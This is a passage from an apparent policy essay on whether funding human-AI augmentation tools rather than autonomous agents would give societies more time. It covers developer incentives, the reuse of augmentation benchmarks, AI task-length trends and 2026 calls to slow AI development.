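Augmentation tools and autonomous agents therefore seem to share most of their underlying abilities and differ in the last stages of training and in the interface. Funders who want to favour augmentation should concentrate on those parts, because funding generally smarter models would do little to change which is developed first.

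### Whether developers will change direction

Weston and Foerster point out that models became much better at programming after developers deliberately worked on it, and they expect collaboration to improve in the same way. This shows that developers can influence which abilities AI gains, but competition gives them more reason to build agents than collaborative tools. OpenAI has set a date for an automated AI researcher, and no benchmark for human-AI teams has comparable funding.

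Proponents can reply that companies also sell what customers demand. The Intelligence Curse cites Cursor, a programming tool that left its user in charge and was the fastest-growing AI start-up when the essays appeared. But programmers have since handed much more of their work to agents, so the example now shows that a popular tool can win the market and later lose it.

Another obstacle is that developers could easily use work on augmentation to build autonomous agents. A developer could use a benchmark for human-AI teams to identify what people still do better, then train agents to do it. Luo and colleagues hope their benchmark will contribute to "truly autonomous coding agents". Realistic simulated users pose the same problem, because a model that supplies a user's questions and corrections during training could later supply them in place of the user. Keeping the data private would slow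 this reuse, but it would also prevent other researchers from building on the data.

### Whether a temporary lead is worth having

Some proponents accept that the tools will eventually become agents. Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligent system that can improve itself. They think people will have more chances to guide it before then, but their plan doesn't ensure that people stay in control afterwards. The Intelligence Curse concedes that agents may be the most competitive design in the long run and that augmentation won't last indefinitely. It argues that a few more years in which employers need people would give societies time to pass laws, spread ownership of AI and learn what works.

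That is a reasonable answer if the period is long enough. The essays estimated that AI would take almost seven years to handle month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. At the time, METR's trend showed the length of tasks AI could complete doubling about every seven months. If it now doubles every four months, the same progress would take about four years. A law that took three years to pass would then have one year to make any difference.

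Calls in 2026 to slow down AI development could lengthen this period. One came in an open letter in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. According to the news agency ANI, his essay proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. These steps would add oversight and time, but a company could follow all three and still build autonomous agents, only more slowly.

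Suppose good augmentation tools are two years away and agents that make them obsolete are three years away. Delaying all AI development by a year would move both dates back and leave only one year in which the tools are useful. Delaying only the agents by a year, or finishing the tools a year sooner, would leave two. A general slowdown would still give governments an extra year to prepare, and researchers could use it to test tools on existing models. But it would lengthen the period in which the tools are useful only if somebody kept working on augmentation while work on agents was paused.
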